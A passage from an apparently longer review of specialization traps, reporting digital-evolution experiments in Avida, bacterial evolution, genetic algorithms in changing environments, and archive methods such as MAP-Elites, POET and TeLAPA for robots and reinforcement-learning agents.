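Survivors from communities where EQU had not returned showed no sign of being worse than the others at evolving it, with a success rate in the middle of the range. In one of these communities, only two descendants of the EQU lineage survived the famine, yet all 20 replays from one of those survivors evolved EQU. The founder's descendants faced no competition from other lineages in a replay, so the replays measured what a lineage could evolve if it persisted. In the original communities, however, many EQU lineages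 died out within the first 5,000 updates of recovery.

Individual founders differed much more than the four groups did. One founder's descendants evolved EQU in only 3 of 20 replays, while those of five others evolved it in all 20. Even relatives from the same community could differ widely. In one case, descendants of the most abundant survivor evolved EQU in 6 of 20 replays, but descendants of the program that had given rise to the later EQU performers evolved it in all 20, usually within 5,000 updates.

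Yedid ran no fresh learner alongside the replays, but the first stage of the experiment provides a rough substitute. In that stage, 87 of 100 communities starting from the original ancestor evolved EQU within 100,000 updates. Survivors of the famine evolved it in 624 of 900 replays, or 69%, over the same number of updates. Adapting to scarcity thus seems to have left the average survivor less likely to evolve EQU than the original ancestor, even though the survivor descended from programs that had performed it. That would be a specialization trap, though a mild one on average. Some founders were clearly not trapped, while others were severely affected, such as the one with 3 successes in 20 replays. These figures are success rates rather than times, so they do not give a savings ratio.

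A separate experiment supports the idea that adaptation to scarcity slowed recovery. Yedid killed most members of each community at random instead of cutting the supply of resources, so the survivors had not adapted to anything new. Activity at the lower three levels of the food web recovered quickly. After a famine, those levels took 3.7 to 4.7 times as long to recover, and activity at the EQU level had still not returned to its former average when the experiment ended. Part of the difference arose because random killing usually spared some programs that could perform the harder functions. But when Yedid picked survivors with short generation times, like those the famine had favoured, recovery was slow again.

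### How much of the old code returned

Having performed EQU in the past gave a lineage some advantage in evolving it again. Yedid also started replays from the actual ancestors of later EQU performers, taken from the end of the famine. EQU evolved in 299 of 360 replays (83%) when the lineage had performed it before, compared with 406 of 620 (65%) when it never had. This difference was not statistically significant, but the lineages with EQU in their past also evolved it significantly faster. Because all of these founders had been through the famine, the comparison can show whether a trace of the old ability remained, but not whether specialization during the famine made EQU harder to evolve.

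To look for traces of EQU, Yedid found the last ancestor in each lineage that performed it, used the same method as Ostrowski to identify the instructions that ancestor needed to do so, and followed those instructions through the famine. Communities that kept EQU preserved almost all of them. Lineages that regained it had kept between 9% and 100%, with an average of 38% where the famine had removed EQU and 62% where the lineage had lost it earlier, though the difference was not significant. Survivors whose own lineage did not regain EQU had kept about a quarter of the instructions.

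Only some of the surviving instructions became part of EQU again. Old instructions made up an average of 27% of the new version in lineages that lost EQU during the famine, and 45% in those that had lost it before. The share ranged from 0% to 93%. In one lineage, 15 of the original 16 instructions survived, and 13 of them were among the 18 that the new version needed. Replays founded by that lineage's ancestor regained EQU in a median of 163 updates, whereas those founded by its most abundant relative took 33,576. In another lineage, 8 of the original 15 instructions were still present when EQU returned, but the new version used none of them and was in a different section of the genome. Only 3 of the 20 replays from this lineage's founder regained EQU.

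Lineages that had regained EQU tended to succeed in more replays if they had kept more of the old instructions through the famine. The correlation was 0.70 for lineages that had lost EQU during the famine and 0.64 for those that had lost it earlier, but each correlation is based on only about ten lineages. Yedid found no significant correlation among survivors from the other communities, so retained code predicted recovery only where recovery had already happened once, which limits its use for forecasting. Retained code was not essential either. One founder kept just 4 of 9 old instructions, and only 2 of them ended up in the new 12-instruction version, yet all 20 of its replays evolved EQU. Its other functions probably supplied the missing parts.

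Yedid found no significant evidence that EQU returned more easily when its instructions had overlapped with those of other functions, although shared code had protected unrewarded functions in Ostrowski's experiment. Overlap may preserve useful instructions but also make them harder to rearrange without breaking something else. In one lineage, a single mutation converted NOR into EQU, and the program immediately performed EQU 53 times per life cycle. In another, the mutation that produced EQU eliminated XOR and cut the number of times the program performed a third function, ORN, from 36 to 6, while the program performed EQU only once. This made the program much less fit, though its descendants gradually improved.

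These results are consistent with the strict form of Dollo's law, because no lineage that regained EQU reproduced the old version exactly. They do contradict the looser idea that a complex function cannot return at all. Many different programs can compute EQU, so a lineage could regain the function without evolving the same program again.

### Half a million updates in one environment

The famine lasted 5,000 updates in every community, so we can't tell from Yedid's experiment whether a longer famine would have made recovery harder. In *Replaying Life's Virtual Tape*, Bundy (2021), working with Ofria and Lenski, varied the length of adaptation. They asked whether populations can adapt to one environment for so long that selection in another can no longer overcome the effects of their past. Michael Travisano and colleagues had raised this possibility in 1995. They found that populations of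 *E. coli* that had diverged during 2,000 generations on glucose lost most of their differences in 1,000 generations on the sugar maltose, and speculated that a much longer history might have effects that selection could not erase.

Bundy's experiment measures adaptation to new rewards, not the recovery of a lost function, because no reward was removed and later restored. It used 76 logic functions with two or three inputs, and left out EQU. Bundy ranked the functions by difficulty and assigned them alternately to two sets of 38, so that the sets were about equally hard. Ten populations, all descended from one program that could copy itself but compute nothing, then evolved for 500,000 updates, or about 66,000 generations, in an environment that rewarded one of the sets.

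Bundy sampled the most common program in each population after 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000 updates. Each of these 30 programs founded ten populations in each of two new environments, 600 in all. The overlapping environment rewarded the 38 functions that had earned rewards before and 38 new ones. The other environment, which Bundy called orthogonal, rewarded only the new functions. Every population evolved for 100,000 updates.

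### Separating adaptation, chance and history

The analysis, which Travisano and colleagues devised, starts from the logarithm of each population's final fitness. In Avida, fitness is the rate at which a program gains energy divided by the number of instructions it must execute to reproduce. For a given environment and length of history, there are ten founders with ten populations each. The final log fitness *y* of population *j* from founder *i* can be written as

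*y*ᵢⱼ = overall mean + *h*ᵢ + *c*ᵢⱼ,

where *h*ᵢ is shared by all ten populations from the same founder, and *c*ᵢⱼ is what distinguishes one of those populations from the other nine.

Adaptation is the overall mean minus the average log fitness of the founders at the start. Because Bundy used logarithms to base 10, an adaptation of 1 corresponds to a typical tenfold rise in fitness. Chance is the standard deviation of *c*. The ten populations began with identical programs in identical conditions, so only random mutations and random deaths can have separated them. History is the standard deviation of *h*, which reflects lasting differences between founders. The averages of the ten founder groups would vary a little even if all the founders were equivalent, so the calculation removes that part:

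history² = variance of the ten group averages − chance² ÷ 10.

All three quantities are on the same scale, so they can be compared directly. History in this sense measures how much the founders' different pasts still separate their descendants. It can be large even if a long past has done no harm, for instance when every founder starts with an advantage but some have a larger one.

### Why a long history mattered in only one environment

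In the overlapping environment, the effect of adaptation was several times as large as that of history when the founders had spent only 20,000 updates in the first environment. As that period grew longer, the effect of adaptation shrank and that of history grew. When the founders had spent 500,000 updates there, the effect of history was at least as large as that of adaptation throughout the 100,000 updates in the new environment.

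In the orthogonal environment, adaptation was about equally large whatever the length of the founders' history. The effect of history again increased with time spent in the first environment, but within a few thousand updates the effect of adaptation exceeded that of even the longest history. In all ten of the original lineages, a longer history reduced later adaptation more in the overlapping environment than in the orthogonal one.

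The founders' existing abilities mostly explain these results. Founders with the longest history already performed many of the functions that the overlapping environment continued to reward, so they started with high fitness and had less to gain. Their starting fitness also varied widely because some could perform many more functions than others. The orthogonal environment did not reward those functions, so these founders lost most of their head start, and all founders had nearly everything still to gain.

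Bundy repeated the experiment with the shortest and longest histories and traced how fitness in the first environment changed as populations adapted to the second. In the overlapping environment, 6% of lineages with a short history ended up less fit in the first environment than their founder, compared with 52% of lineages with a long history. Founders with a short history still had many of the original 38 functions to discover, and each discovery was useful in both environments. In the orthogonal environment, the figures were 86% and 91%, which did not differ significantly. Programs in that environment often lost the old functions while acquiring new ones.

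Bundy interprets the smaller gains in the overlapping environment as a sign that a long history constrains adaptation. They are not evidence of a specialization trap, because founders with a long history had less left to gain, and Bundy did not compare how long founders with different histories took to reach the same fitness. The results from the orthogonal environment count against a trap. Founders with a long history began with higher average fitness there too, because they had picked up some of the new functions as a side effect of evolving the old ones. They then gained about as much as the others, so they cannot have ended up behind on average.

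In *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution*, Wagenaar and Adami (2004) had already found a similar pattern in digital organisms, which adapted more slowly and were more influenced by history when the old and new environments were alike. They also found that populations that had developed few functions in their original environment could not acquire them in the new one. Even the least capable of Bundy's founders in the repeated experiment could perform five functions. New functions in Avida are usually built from parts of existing ones, which may be why none of Bundy's populations became stuck. But these populations had not reached a fitness plateau in the first environment, and Bundy proposes extending that stage to a billion updates to see whether constraints appear that were not seen after half a million.

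## Digital organisms in environments that keep changing

Yedid's communities went through one famine, and Bundy's populations moved to new rewards once. If an environment alternates between the same two states, a lineage that loses a function will need it again, and lineages that regain it quickly should leave more descendants after each switch. But selection acts on present reproduction, and no program receives processor time for how easily mutations could adapt it to the other state. Biologists therefore still debate how far selection can favour evolvability, the capacity to produce useful variation through mutation.

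### Two states and several speeds

Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, studied evolution in a changing environment using Avida, with populations of up to 22,500 programs of exactly 100 instructions each. The environment had two states, A and B. Performing any of three logic functions doubled a program's processor speed in state A but brought a 20% penalty in state B. Three other functions had the reverse effects, so no program could do well in both states.

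Twenty populations evolved for about 30,000 generations under each of six regimes. Two regimes stayed in one state throughout. Three alternated between states A and B, switching every 3, 30 or 300 generations on average. In the sixth, a random draw about every 30 generations determined which of the six functions were rewarded.

The researchers then took the most common program from each population and made every version of it with one or two instructions changed, more than three million in all. They counted the mutants that performed exactly the right functions for the other state.

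| Regime | Median number of mutants suited to the other state |
|---|---|
| Always state A | 1 |
| Always state B | 0 |
| Random rewards, about every 30 generations | 16 |
| Alternating every 300 generations | 4,556 |
| Alternating every 30 generations | 45,802.5 |

When the environment switched every 30 generations, about 1.5% of all mutants were suited to its other state. Programs with more of these mutants did not have more mutants that failed to replicate, so having them did not make the programs more fragile. Switching every 3 generations produced fewer suitable mutants.

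Ancestry records showed the same advantage during evolution. After a switch, lineages in the 30-generation regime took a median of 3 updates to adapt fully, less than one generation, compared with 19 updates in the 300-generation regime. In the faster regime, mutants suited to the new environment were already plentiful before each switch, while in the slower one they built up gradually afterwards. Kumawat and colleagues concluded that lineages in the faster regime had settled near a boundary in the space of possible genomes, where a program performs one set of functions and many of its mutants perform the other.

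### What a few mutations are worth

Two programs can replicate equally fast today and still differ enormously in how soon their descendants can change. Suppose program P needs one particular substitution to suit the other state, and program Q needs five. Assume 22,500 births per generation, an error rate of 0.001 per instruction, and an equal chance that an error produces any of the 25 other instructions. The chance of a particular substitution in one copy is then

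*p* = 0.001 ÷ 25 = 0.00004.

Assume also that only one set of substitutions works, that other errors make no difference, and that a suitable mutant always survives. If an incomplete set is fatal, all *d* substitutions must happen in the same copy, and the expected wait in generations is

*T* = 1 ÷ (22,500 × *p*ᵈ).

For P this gives about 1.1 generations. For Q it gives about 4 × 10¹⁷, so the change will never happen.

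That is the worst case for Q. In a much more favorable case, each of the five substitutions helps on its own, they can occur in any order, and each takes ten generations to spread before the next one arises. The waits for the mutations then add up to 1.1 × (1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1), or about 2.5 generations. Four rounds of spreading add 40, for a total of about 43. If the environment switches every 30 generations, it will have switched back before Q's descendants have all five substitutions. Neutral intermediate steps would put the wait somewhere between these two cases.

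In an environment that never changes, selection favours neither P nor Q, and random mutations can move a population from one to the other. When the environment switches regularly, selection favours P's descendants.

### Mutation rates that evolve

The researchers next let the mutation rate itself evolve, with each offspring inheriting its parent's rate plus a small random change. From a starting rate of 0.001 errors per instruction, the median rate fell to 0.0000074 in constant state A, but only to 0.00092 when the state alternated every 30 generations. From a starting rate of 0.0001, the rate fell to 0.000016 in state A and rose to 0.00019 in the alternating regime. In these runs, fluctuation did more to keep the rate from collapsing than to raise it. The random regime also kept rates high, but switching every 3 generations did not.

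Kumawat and colleagues tested whether this readiness extended to unfamiliar conditions by moving programs to an environment that rewarded 127 new functions. Programs that had evolved at a fixed mutation rate did about equally well whichever regime they came from, so being close to the other state's functions did not help them acquire new ones. Among programs whose mutation rates had evolved, those from the 30-generation regime acquired a median of 42.3 functions, compared with 30 for the original ancestor and 17.9 for programs from the 3-generation regime. Programs from the constant regimes also acquired fewer than the ancestor.

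The ancestor serves as a fresh learner here, so the populations from constant and very fast regimes were in a specialization trap. Accurate copying caused the trap. The same differences appeared when the researchers gave the evolved mutation rates to programs from the fixed-rate experiment, and vanished when they reset the evolved programs to the original rate. They held mutation rates constant during these tests, so a trapped population could not escape by evolving a higher rate.

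### Remnants of a function that comes and goes

In an earlier Avida experiment, Canino-Koning, Wiser and Ofria (2019, *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration*) looked more closely at what happens to the code. They started from a program that could perform both XOR and EQU, using largely the same instructions for both. XOR always multiplied processor speed by 8. EQU always multiplied it by 32 in the constant regime. In the "benign" regime, the EQU reward was switched on and off, and in the "harsh" regime it alternated with an equally large penalty, which divided speed by 32. A full cycle took about 30 generations, and 50 populations went through 200 cycles of each changing regime or spent the same time in the constant one.

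EQU remained common in the constant regime. In the benign regime, it declined whenever the reward stopped and recovered quickly when the reward resumed. In the harsh regime, it vanished and returned abruptly. Each harsh switch killed off most lineages, and new variants took over the population 88 times on average, compared with 21 in the benign regime and 18 in the constant one.

Under constant rewards, XOR and EQU continued to share most of their instructions, but in the changing regimes EQU came to depend on many instructions, scattered through the genome, that XOR did not use. Shared code had protected unrewarded functions in Ostrowski's programs, but here it would have been a disadvantage, because a program could not switch off EQU without risking damage to XOR.

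Many instructions that had once contributed to EQU survived unchanged after a mutation elsewhere disabled the function. Harsh-regime genomes contained significantly more of these remnants than the others. To see whether such genomes could recover EQU more easily, the researchers tested all 3,025 single substitutions in the most common program from each population, then tested further mutations in the versions that had lost EQU. Programs from both changing regimes lost EQU more easily than those from the constant one. They also regained it more easily through one more mutation that did not reverse the first.

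The evidence that remnants make EQU easier to regain is weak. The numbers of working and remnant instructions together explained about 47% of the variation in how easily programs regained EQU, and the working instructions accounted for most of that. A function spread over many instructions can be broken in more places and perhaps repaired in more ways. Canino-Koning and colleagues leave open how remnants contribute.

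Organisms could then earn a small reward, a 1.2-fold speed-up, for each of dozens of new functions. Populations that stayed in the harsh regime discovered fewer of these functions than populations that stayed in the benign one, probably because the reward was small compared with the swings in EQU's value. When the harsh alternation stopped, populations from that regime discovered new functions slowly at first but caught up with those from the constant regime. Populations from the benign regime ended up performing slightly more functions than those from the constant one, but the difference was not significant. Evolving in a constant environment had therefore made EQU harder to regain but had not done much harm to the discovery of new functions.

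### When readiness does not evolve

The example of P and Q shows why the rate of change matters. If switches are 300 generations apart, a lineage has time to mutate away from the boundary between the two sets of functions. If they are 3 generations apart, a suitable mutant may appear but cannot spread before the environment switches back. The best interval probably depends on population size and mutation rate, since both affect how long a suitable mutant takes to appear, so 30 generations is unlikely to be best in general.

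A high mutation rate can also reduce readiness. At a fixed high rate, programs that switched every 300 generations had fewer suitable mutants nearby, presumably because frequent mutations favour genomes that mutations do not easily alter. When programs switched every 30 generations, the number of suitable mutants rose with the mutation rate to an estimated peak at 0.0018 per instruction, then declined.

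Irregular timing is less of an obstacle than unfamiliar conditions. Readiness still evolved when Kumawat and colleagues varied the interval between switches, but not when they randomized which functions earned rewards. *Evolution and Evolvability in Changing Environments* (Canino-Koning, 2017), the dissertation behind the EQU experiment, reports that irregular switching made the harsh regime less effective at producing programs that regained EQU easily, and the benign regime more effective.

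Even a regular cycle at a suitable speed may not make populations better at adapting to each change. In *The variability of evolvability* (2025), Petak, Frati and colleagues simulated networks of genes that had to produce target patterns, and switched between two targets every 300 generations. They tested 105 pairs of targets and examined 15 in detail. Populations produced a growing share of improved offspring after each switch in only two of the 15. In two others, populations evolved a more complete solution, a single network that responded to its starting conditions and produced whichever pattern was required. The Avida programs in Kumawat's experiment could not do this because they could not sense the state of their environment.

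For some pairs, adapting to the first target created a specialization trap, leaving a population less able to evolve the second target than a random population was. In one such case, the networks had reached the best possible solution to the first target but were on a wide plateau of low fitness for the second, where most mutations had no effect on fitness. Petak and colleagues could not predict such outcomes from the patterns themselves. The best predictor was how much the fitness of mutants varied when scored against the next target.

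A stable period early in evolution can even help agents cope with later change. In *Big Brains and Changing Environments*, Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke (2026) evolved neural networks that controlled foraging agents, and each agent used energy in proportion to the size of its network. In some runs, food colours stayed fixed for the first 100 or 200 of 1,100 generations. These runs ended with larger networks, and their agents foraged better under unpredictable colour changes than agents that had evolved only in changing environments. Under predictable changes, performance did not differ significantly. The result suggests that an easy environment can let agents build capacity that would take too much energy to evolve in a changing one. It does not show that long specialization is harmless, because the stable period was short and the agents also learned during their lifetimes.

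### Bacteria with no second chance

Living bacteria have since evolved both kinds of readiness seen in Avida. In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey forced lineages of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* to alternate between a form that makes cellulose and grows as a mat, and one that does not. They started each round from a single colony, so the other form had to arise by new mutation within three or six days. If it did not, they replaced the lineage with a copy of a surviving one.

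Two of the four groups of lineages evolved DNA repair defects that raised their overall mutation rates 300-fold or more. In a third group, mutations could readily switch one regulatory gene off and on. A sequence of seven DNA letters in the gene became prone to duplication, which disabled the gene, and to deletion of the extra copy, which restored it. The rate of these mutations rose about 10,000-fold, and the share of lineages that failed at each transition fell from 26% to 10%.

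Other mutations could disable the same gene and produce the same form, but some were irreparable, and lineages that acquired them died out at the next transition. Much like program Q, these lineages were as fit as their rivals until they had to change back. The fourth group died out at its 48th transition, and without replacement all four would have gone extinct early. Repeated change removed lineages that lacked the ability to return, rather than preserving that ability in every lineage.

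### Parasites as a changing environment

The pressure to change can also come from other organisms. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) added parasitic programs to Avida. Hosts obtained resources by performing any of nine logic functions, with no extra reward for harder ones. A parasite could infect a host if they shared at least one function, and then took 80% of the host's processor time. A host could escape by switching to a function that nearby parasites did not perform.

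All hosts began with only NOT, one of the two simplest functions. The function EQU evolved in 17 of 50 populations with parasites and in none of 50 without. Individual parasites often performed four or five functions, including ones that hosts had abandoned. Returning to earlier functions was therefore often unsafe, so instead of cycling among a few easy functions, hosts had to find new and usually harder ones.

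Mutations that swapped one function for another were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites as in hosts that had evolved without them. The hosts that had evolved with parasites were still more evolvable when Zaman and colleagues compared only pairs that performed identical functions, so the complexity of their functions did not fully explain the difference.

Hosts evolved more complex functions against parasites that could respond to them than against a fixed mix of parasites or a replay of the changes recorded in an earlier run. Hosts facing fixed or replayed parasites still evolved more complex functions than hosts alone. When the researchers removed the parasites halfway through, the hosts' functions became simpler but remained more complex than those of hosts that had never met a parasite.

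## Evolutionary algorithms that converge before the target moves

The programs that coped best with Kumawat's alternating environment had genomes that prepared them for change. A population can also be prepared because its members differ, so that some already suit the new conditions. Evolutionary algorithms, which engineers use to search for good designs and schedules, tend to eliminate these differences as they run.

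### How a population loses its variation

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, often encoded as strings of bits. In each generation it scores every candidate, copies the better ones more often, recombines pairs of copies (crossover) and flips a few bits at random (mutation). If the number of copies of the best string doubles every generation, one copy fills a population of 100 in about seven generations, since 2⁷ is 128. The other strings disappear, including any that score badly now but would score well later. Crossover then produces nothing new, because recombining identical strings gives the same string. Only mutation still creates variation, and its rate is usually low.

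This loss does little harm on a fixed problem once the algorithm has found a good solution. Cobb and Grefenstette (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms for Tracking Changing Environments*, explain that researchers had tuned genetic algorithms for such problems, with strong selection and little mutation. When the best solution moves, an algorithm with these settings often cannot redirect its search.

### Four bits from the new optimum

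In a simple example, a population of 100 eight-bit strings evolves with a mutation rate of 0.001 per bit. At first, a string's score is the number of its bits that match 11110000, and the population converges on that string. Then the scoring changes so that 11111111 scores 10, 11110000 scores 5, and every other string scores 0.

The converged population is in a specialization trap because a mutant with only some of the four required changes scores worse than its parent, so all four must happen in the same copy. The chance of that is about 0.001⁴, or one in a trillion, so with 100 copies per generation the expected wait is about ten billion generations. By contrast, a new population of 100 random strings has about a one-in-three chance of containing 11111111 at the start.

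If one copy of 11111111 had survived, the population would not need any new mutations, and that copy's descendants could take over in about seven generations. Two partial variants might also be enough if they are paired before selection removes them. For example, crossing 11111100 with 11110011 after the sixth bit produces 11111111.

The example is deliberately harsh. As with program Q's substitutions in Avida, the wait would be far shorter if each change helped on its own. Convergence is most damaging when the new optimum is on a separate peak, with worse solutions in between.

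### Raised mutation and random newcomers

Helen Cobb and John Grefenstette, both at the US Naval Research Laboratory, each proposed a way to restore variation. Cobb's triggered hypermutation, from 1990, temporarily raises the mutation rate whenever the best score, averaged over recent generations, gets worse. Grefenstette's method, from 1992, replaces part of the population with random strings in every generation, whether or not anything has changed.

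Both methods would let the population in the example reach 11111111. With a mutation rate of 0.4 per bit, it would appear after about three generations, but a string would have less than a 2% chance of being copied without error. With 40 random newcomers per generation, it would appear after about seven generations, and the other 60 strings would still be copied almost perfectly.

In 1993 Cobb and Grefenstette compared the two methods with a third, a permanently high mutation rate. Populations of 100 strings, each encoding a position in 32 bits, searched a landscape of hills for the highest point. The researchers moved all the hills steadily, moved only the highest hill every 20 generations, or alternated between two landscapes. They ran each selected setting 35 times.

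When the hills moved steadily, a constant mutation rate of 0.10 kept up with the peak better than random newcomers at any replacement rate tested. Hypermutation matched constant mutation only if its raised rate was at least 0.20. When the highest hill jumped every 20 generations, the three methods did about equally well, but hypermutation was more erratic and needed a rate of 0.40. Random newcomers did best when the whole landscape switched. Recovery was fastest when they replaced only 5% to 10% of the population per generation, because the rest could preserve solutions that became useful again when the old landscape returned.

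Constant mutation and random newcomers lowered the population's average score because they kept adding poor solutions even when nothing changed. Hypermutation mostly avoided this, but a new, higher peak elsewhere would not trigger it, because the current best solution would score as well as before. The comparison used the best setting found for each kind of change, which an engineer would not know in advance. No algorithm restarted from a random population after a change, so the results show how well each method followed the optimum, but not whether it did better than a fresh learner.

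### What current methods use

Researchers still treat convergence as a central difficulty in changing optimization problems. *A Decoupled Basis-Vector-Driven Generative Framework for Dynamic Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) warns that after a sudden change, a highly converged population may stay trapped around the previous optimum. Both early remedies remain in use. In *On the use of evolutionary optimization* (2026), an algorithm schedules work in an open-pit mine whose resource limits change. If a change leaves too few workable schedules, the algorithm tries to repair some of the unworkable ones by heavy mutation and adds random new ones. Each group is limited to 20% of the population.

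Adding variation is now usually a supplement to other methods, according to *Training-Free Diffusion-Driven Modeling of Pareto Set Evolution for Dynamic Multiobjective Optimization* (2026). Some algorithms maintain several populations, which takes more computation. Others store old solutions for reuse, or use past changes to predict where the optimum will move next. *Clustering-based Transfer Learning for Dynamic Multimodal MultiObjective Evolutionary Algorithm* (2025) describes storing solutions as a method for changes that recur periodically. If the changes do not recur, stored solutions can misdirect the search.

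### Storing the best solution of every kind

Cobb and Grefenstette had suggested saving the strings that newcomers displaced, so that the algorithm could reintroduce them later. MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, builds a more systematic archive. The user chooses one or more features that describe how solutions differ, and the algorithm looks for the best solution at each combination of feature values. *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017) sets out the procedure as a short loop:

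1. Divide the possible feature values into cells, and place some initial solutions in the cells they belong to.
2. Pick a stored solution at random and make a randomly altered copy.
3. Measure the copy's score and its features, which determine its cell.
4. Store the copy if that cell is empty or holds a solution with a lower score. Then return to step 2.

A solution competes only with others in its own cell, so the overall winner cannot displace those in other cells. Suppose we sort the strings in the bit-string example into cells by the number of ones in their last four bits. Under the original scoring, the best string with no ones there is 11110000, and the best with four is 11111111. A full archive would hold only five strings, one per cell, and would contain the new optimum before the scoring changed.

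### A damaged robot with 13,000 gaits

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues used such an archive to help a six-legged robot walk after damage. They described each gait by the share of time each leg spent on the ground. With five possible values for each leg, the archive had 5⁶, or 15,625, cells. MAP-Elites filled about 13,000 of them with the fastest gait it could find for each. This took millions of trials on a simulated, undamaged robot, but researchers only have to do it once for each robot design.

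When the real robot slows down, it tries the gait that looks most promising. It then revises the predicted speed of that gait and of similar ones, so one bad result can rule out a whole region of the archive. It chooses the next gait by balancing high predicted speed against uncertainty. The search stops when a tested gait exceeds 90% of the highest speed still predicted for any gait.

The researchers shortened one leg, cut the power to one, removed one, or removed two. Across these four kinds of damage, the robot took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials to find a new gait. Its median speed was then between 0.17 and 0.24 metres per second, compared with 0.32 for the undamaged robot using the same method. A standard hand-designed gait reached only 0.03 to 0.05 on the damaged robot. With one middle leg missing, many of the gaits that still worked had hardly used that leg. An ordinary search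 for the fastest gait would probably not have kept them.

As a control, Cully and colleagues ran the same kind of search without the archive, directly on the 36 numbers that define a gait, and found no gait that worked. The archive made recovery after the damage faster, but the 66-second recovery time does not include the simulated trials needed to build the archive.

### Walkers that improved on other terrain

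A stored solution can also help in an environment it wasn't selected for. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, trained simulated two-legged walkers on many terrains at once. POET pairs each terrain with a neural network that controls a walker. It creates new terrains by altering existing ones, and keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. It trains each network on its own terrain by testing random variations of the weights and shifting the weights towards the variations that score well. At intervals, it also tests networks from other terrains, and replaces a terrain's current network if one of them does better.

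In one run of POET, a walker on flat ground learned to move forward on its knees. A copy of it went to a new terrain with small stumps, where kneeling made it stumble, and over several hundred rounds of training it learned to stand and jump. POET then moved this copy back to the flat ground, where it continued to improve and reached a score of 349. The original kneeling walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training. When the researchers turned off transfers between terrains and trained the kneeling walker on flat ground for another 3,000 rounds, it remained stuck with nearly the same poor gait, even though its environment had not changed.

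Results beyond this single example also support the value of transfer. In each run, about half of roughly 19,000 replacement attempts found a better network. In three further runs without transfers, POET solved none of the terrains the researchers classed as extremely challenging.

Training directly on a hard terrain also failed. Wang and colleagues trained new networks from random weights on three terrains that POET had created and solved, one with wide gaps, one with rough ground and one with high stumps. The best of five attempts on each scored 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, far below the 230 required for success. The walkers learned to stop before an obstacle because they lost 100 points for falling. In this case, networks that had first trained on other terrains succeeded where the new ones got stuck.

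A control that gradually increased the difficulty from flat ground to a target terrain, with as much training as POET had used, often solved the easiest targets but failed on the harder ones. The choice of targets favoured POET because it had already solved all of them. POET cannot guarantee a solution to a terrain chosen in advance. Each of the main runs took about ten days on 256 processor cores.

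### An archive of policies for recurring tasks

Lillo and Cheney (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Optimization*, used an archive in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Their agents worked through five MiniGrid tasks, small grid-world puzzles that ranged from finding an object to searching a maze for a hidden key. They then repeated the five kinds of task. Each agent's policy, the rule that determines its actions, was a neural network.

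After training on a task, the TeLAPA system randomly changes the network's weights and tests the results. It stores policies that still perform the task well but behave differently from those already stored. The goal is about 256 policies per task. For each one, TeLAPA records the weights, the score and a numerical summary of its behaviour, produced by a second network. That network also changes as tasks accumulate, so TeLAPA recalculates the stored summaries after each update to keep old and new policies comparable.

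When the next task arrives, TeLAPA draws a small, varied group of candidate policies from all its archives. It trains each briefly on the new task and discards those whose final success rate is well below the best. It chooses among the rest based on final success, speed of improvement and average success during the trial. Full training then starts from the chosen policy's original stored weights.

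The table shows how many steps agents needed to regain a target success rate when a task returned, averaged over 20 runs. The target was 90% of the best success rate that agents trained from scratch typically reached. The approximate savings ratios use the new network as the fresh learner.

| Starting point for each task | Steps to target on return (millions) | Approximate savings ratio |
|---|---|---|
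| New network | 7.75 | 1.0 |
| One continuing policy | 6.55 | 1.2 |
| One stored policy per task | 5.49 | 1.4 |
| Archive of policies | 3.35 | 2.3 |

Agents with the archive needed about half as many steps as those with one continuing policy, but the 95% confidence intervals extend about 2 million steps either way, so the two methods' intervals overlap. On average, the continuing policy still relearned slightly faster than a new network, so it was not trapped. The archive also kept its lead when Lillo and Cheney changed the order of the tasks. In reverse order, it needed 1.60 million steps, compared with 5.86 million for the continuing policy. With eight tasks instead of five, the gap was smaller, with the archive needing 4.26 million steps and the continuing policy 5.01 million.

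Storing several policies per task helped partly because the best policy for an old task was often not the best starting point for a new one. In 35.5% of old-new task pairs, a policy nearly as good as the best one on the old task did better than it on the new task. But agents tended to readapt more slowly when the researchers added variety by sometimes using policies from other tasks as parents while building an archive.

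The archive gives the agent other networks to start from, but it did not prevent forgetting and does not preserve plasticity within any single network.

### The price of an archive and the changes it misses

Building an archive can take more experience than it saves. TeLAPA used about 86 million extra steps per run to fill its archives and test candidates, but it saved only about 16 million compared with the continuing policy, or 3.2 million on each of five returning tasks. The extra steps could still be worthwhile if they run in a simulator that needs little compute, or if the same tasks return many more times. TeLAPA also took 1.3 times as long to run as the continuing policy, and its peak memory use was 53 gigabytes, compared with 10. MAP-Elites itself requires a great many evaluations, as Mouret (2018) notes in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*.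 On a regular grid, each added feature also multiplies the number of cells.

An archive preserves variety only in the features used to sort its entries, whether a designer chose those features or the system learned them. If the archive in the bit-string example sorted strings by the number of 1s in the first four bits instead of the last four, every string in a full archive would end in 0000, and the new optimum would be missing. The robot's archive is similarly limited because it contains only gaits that worked in simulation on an undamaged body. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) points out that a related method depends on some of the intact robot's good gaits still working after damage, which happens mainly in complex robots, such as those with many legs.

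An archive does not always help, even when it can represent the change. Lillo and Cheney also tested TeLAPA on three simulated bodies while varying ground friction. It retained earlier skills better than a continuing policy on all three. It also had the highest average performance on a one-legged hopper, by a small margin, but the continuing policy performed better on average on a two-legged walker and a running robot. They tested each body separately because a policy stored for one does not fit another with different sensors and joints.

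## Reinforcement learning agents trained on one task after another

An agent without an archive of policies must start each new task with the weights it had at the end of the previous one. This did no harm in Lillo and Cheney's short sequence of puzzles, but over longer sequences a network can become much worse at learning than it was when its weights were random.

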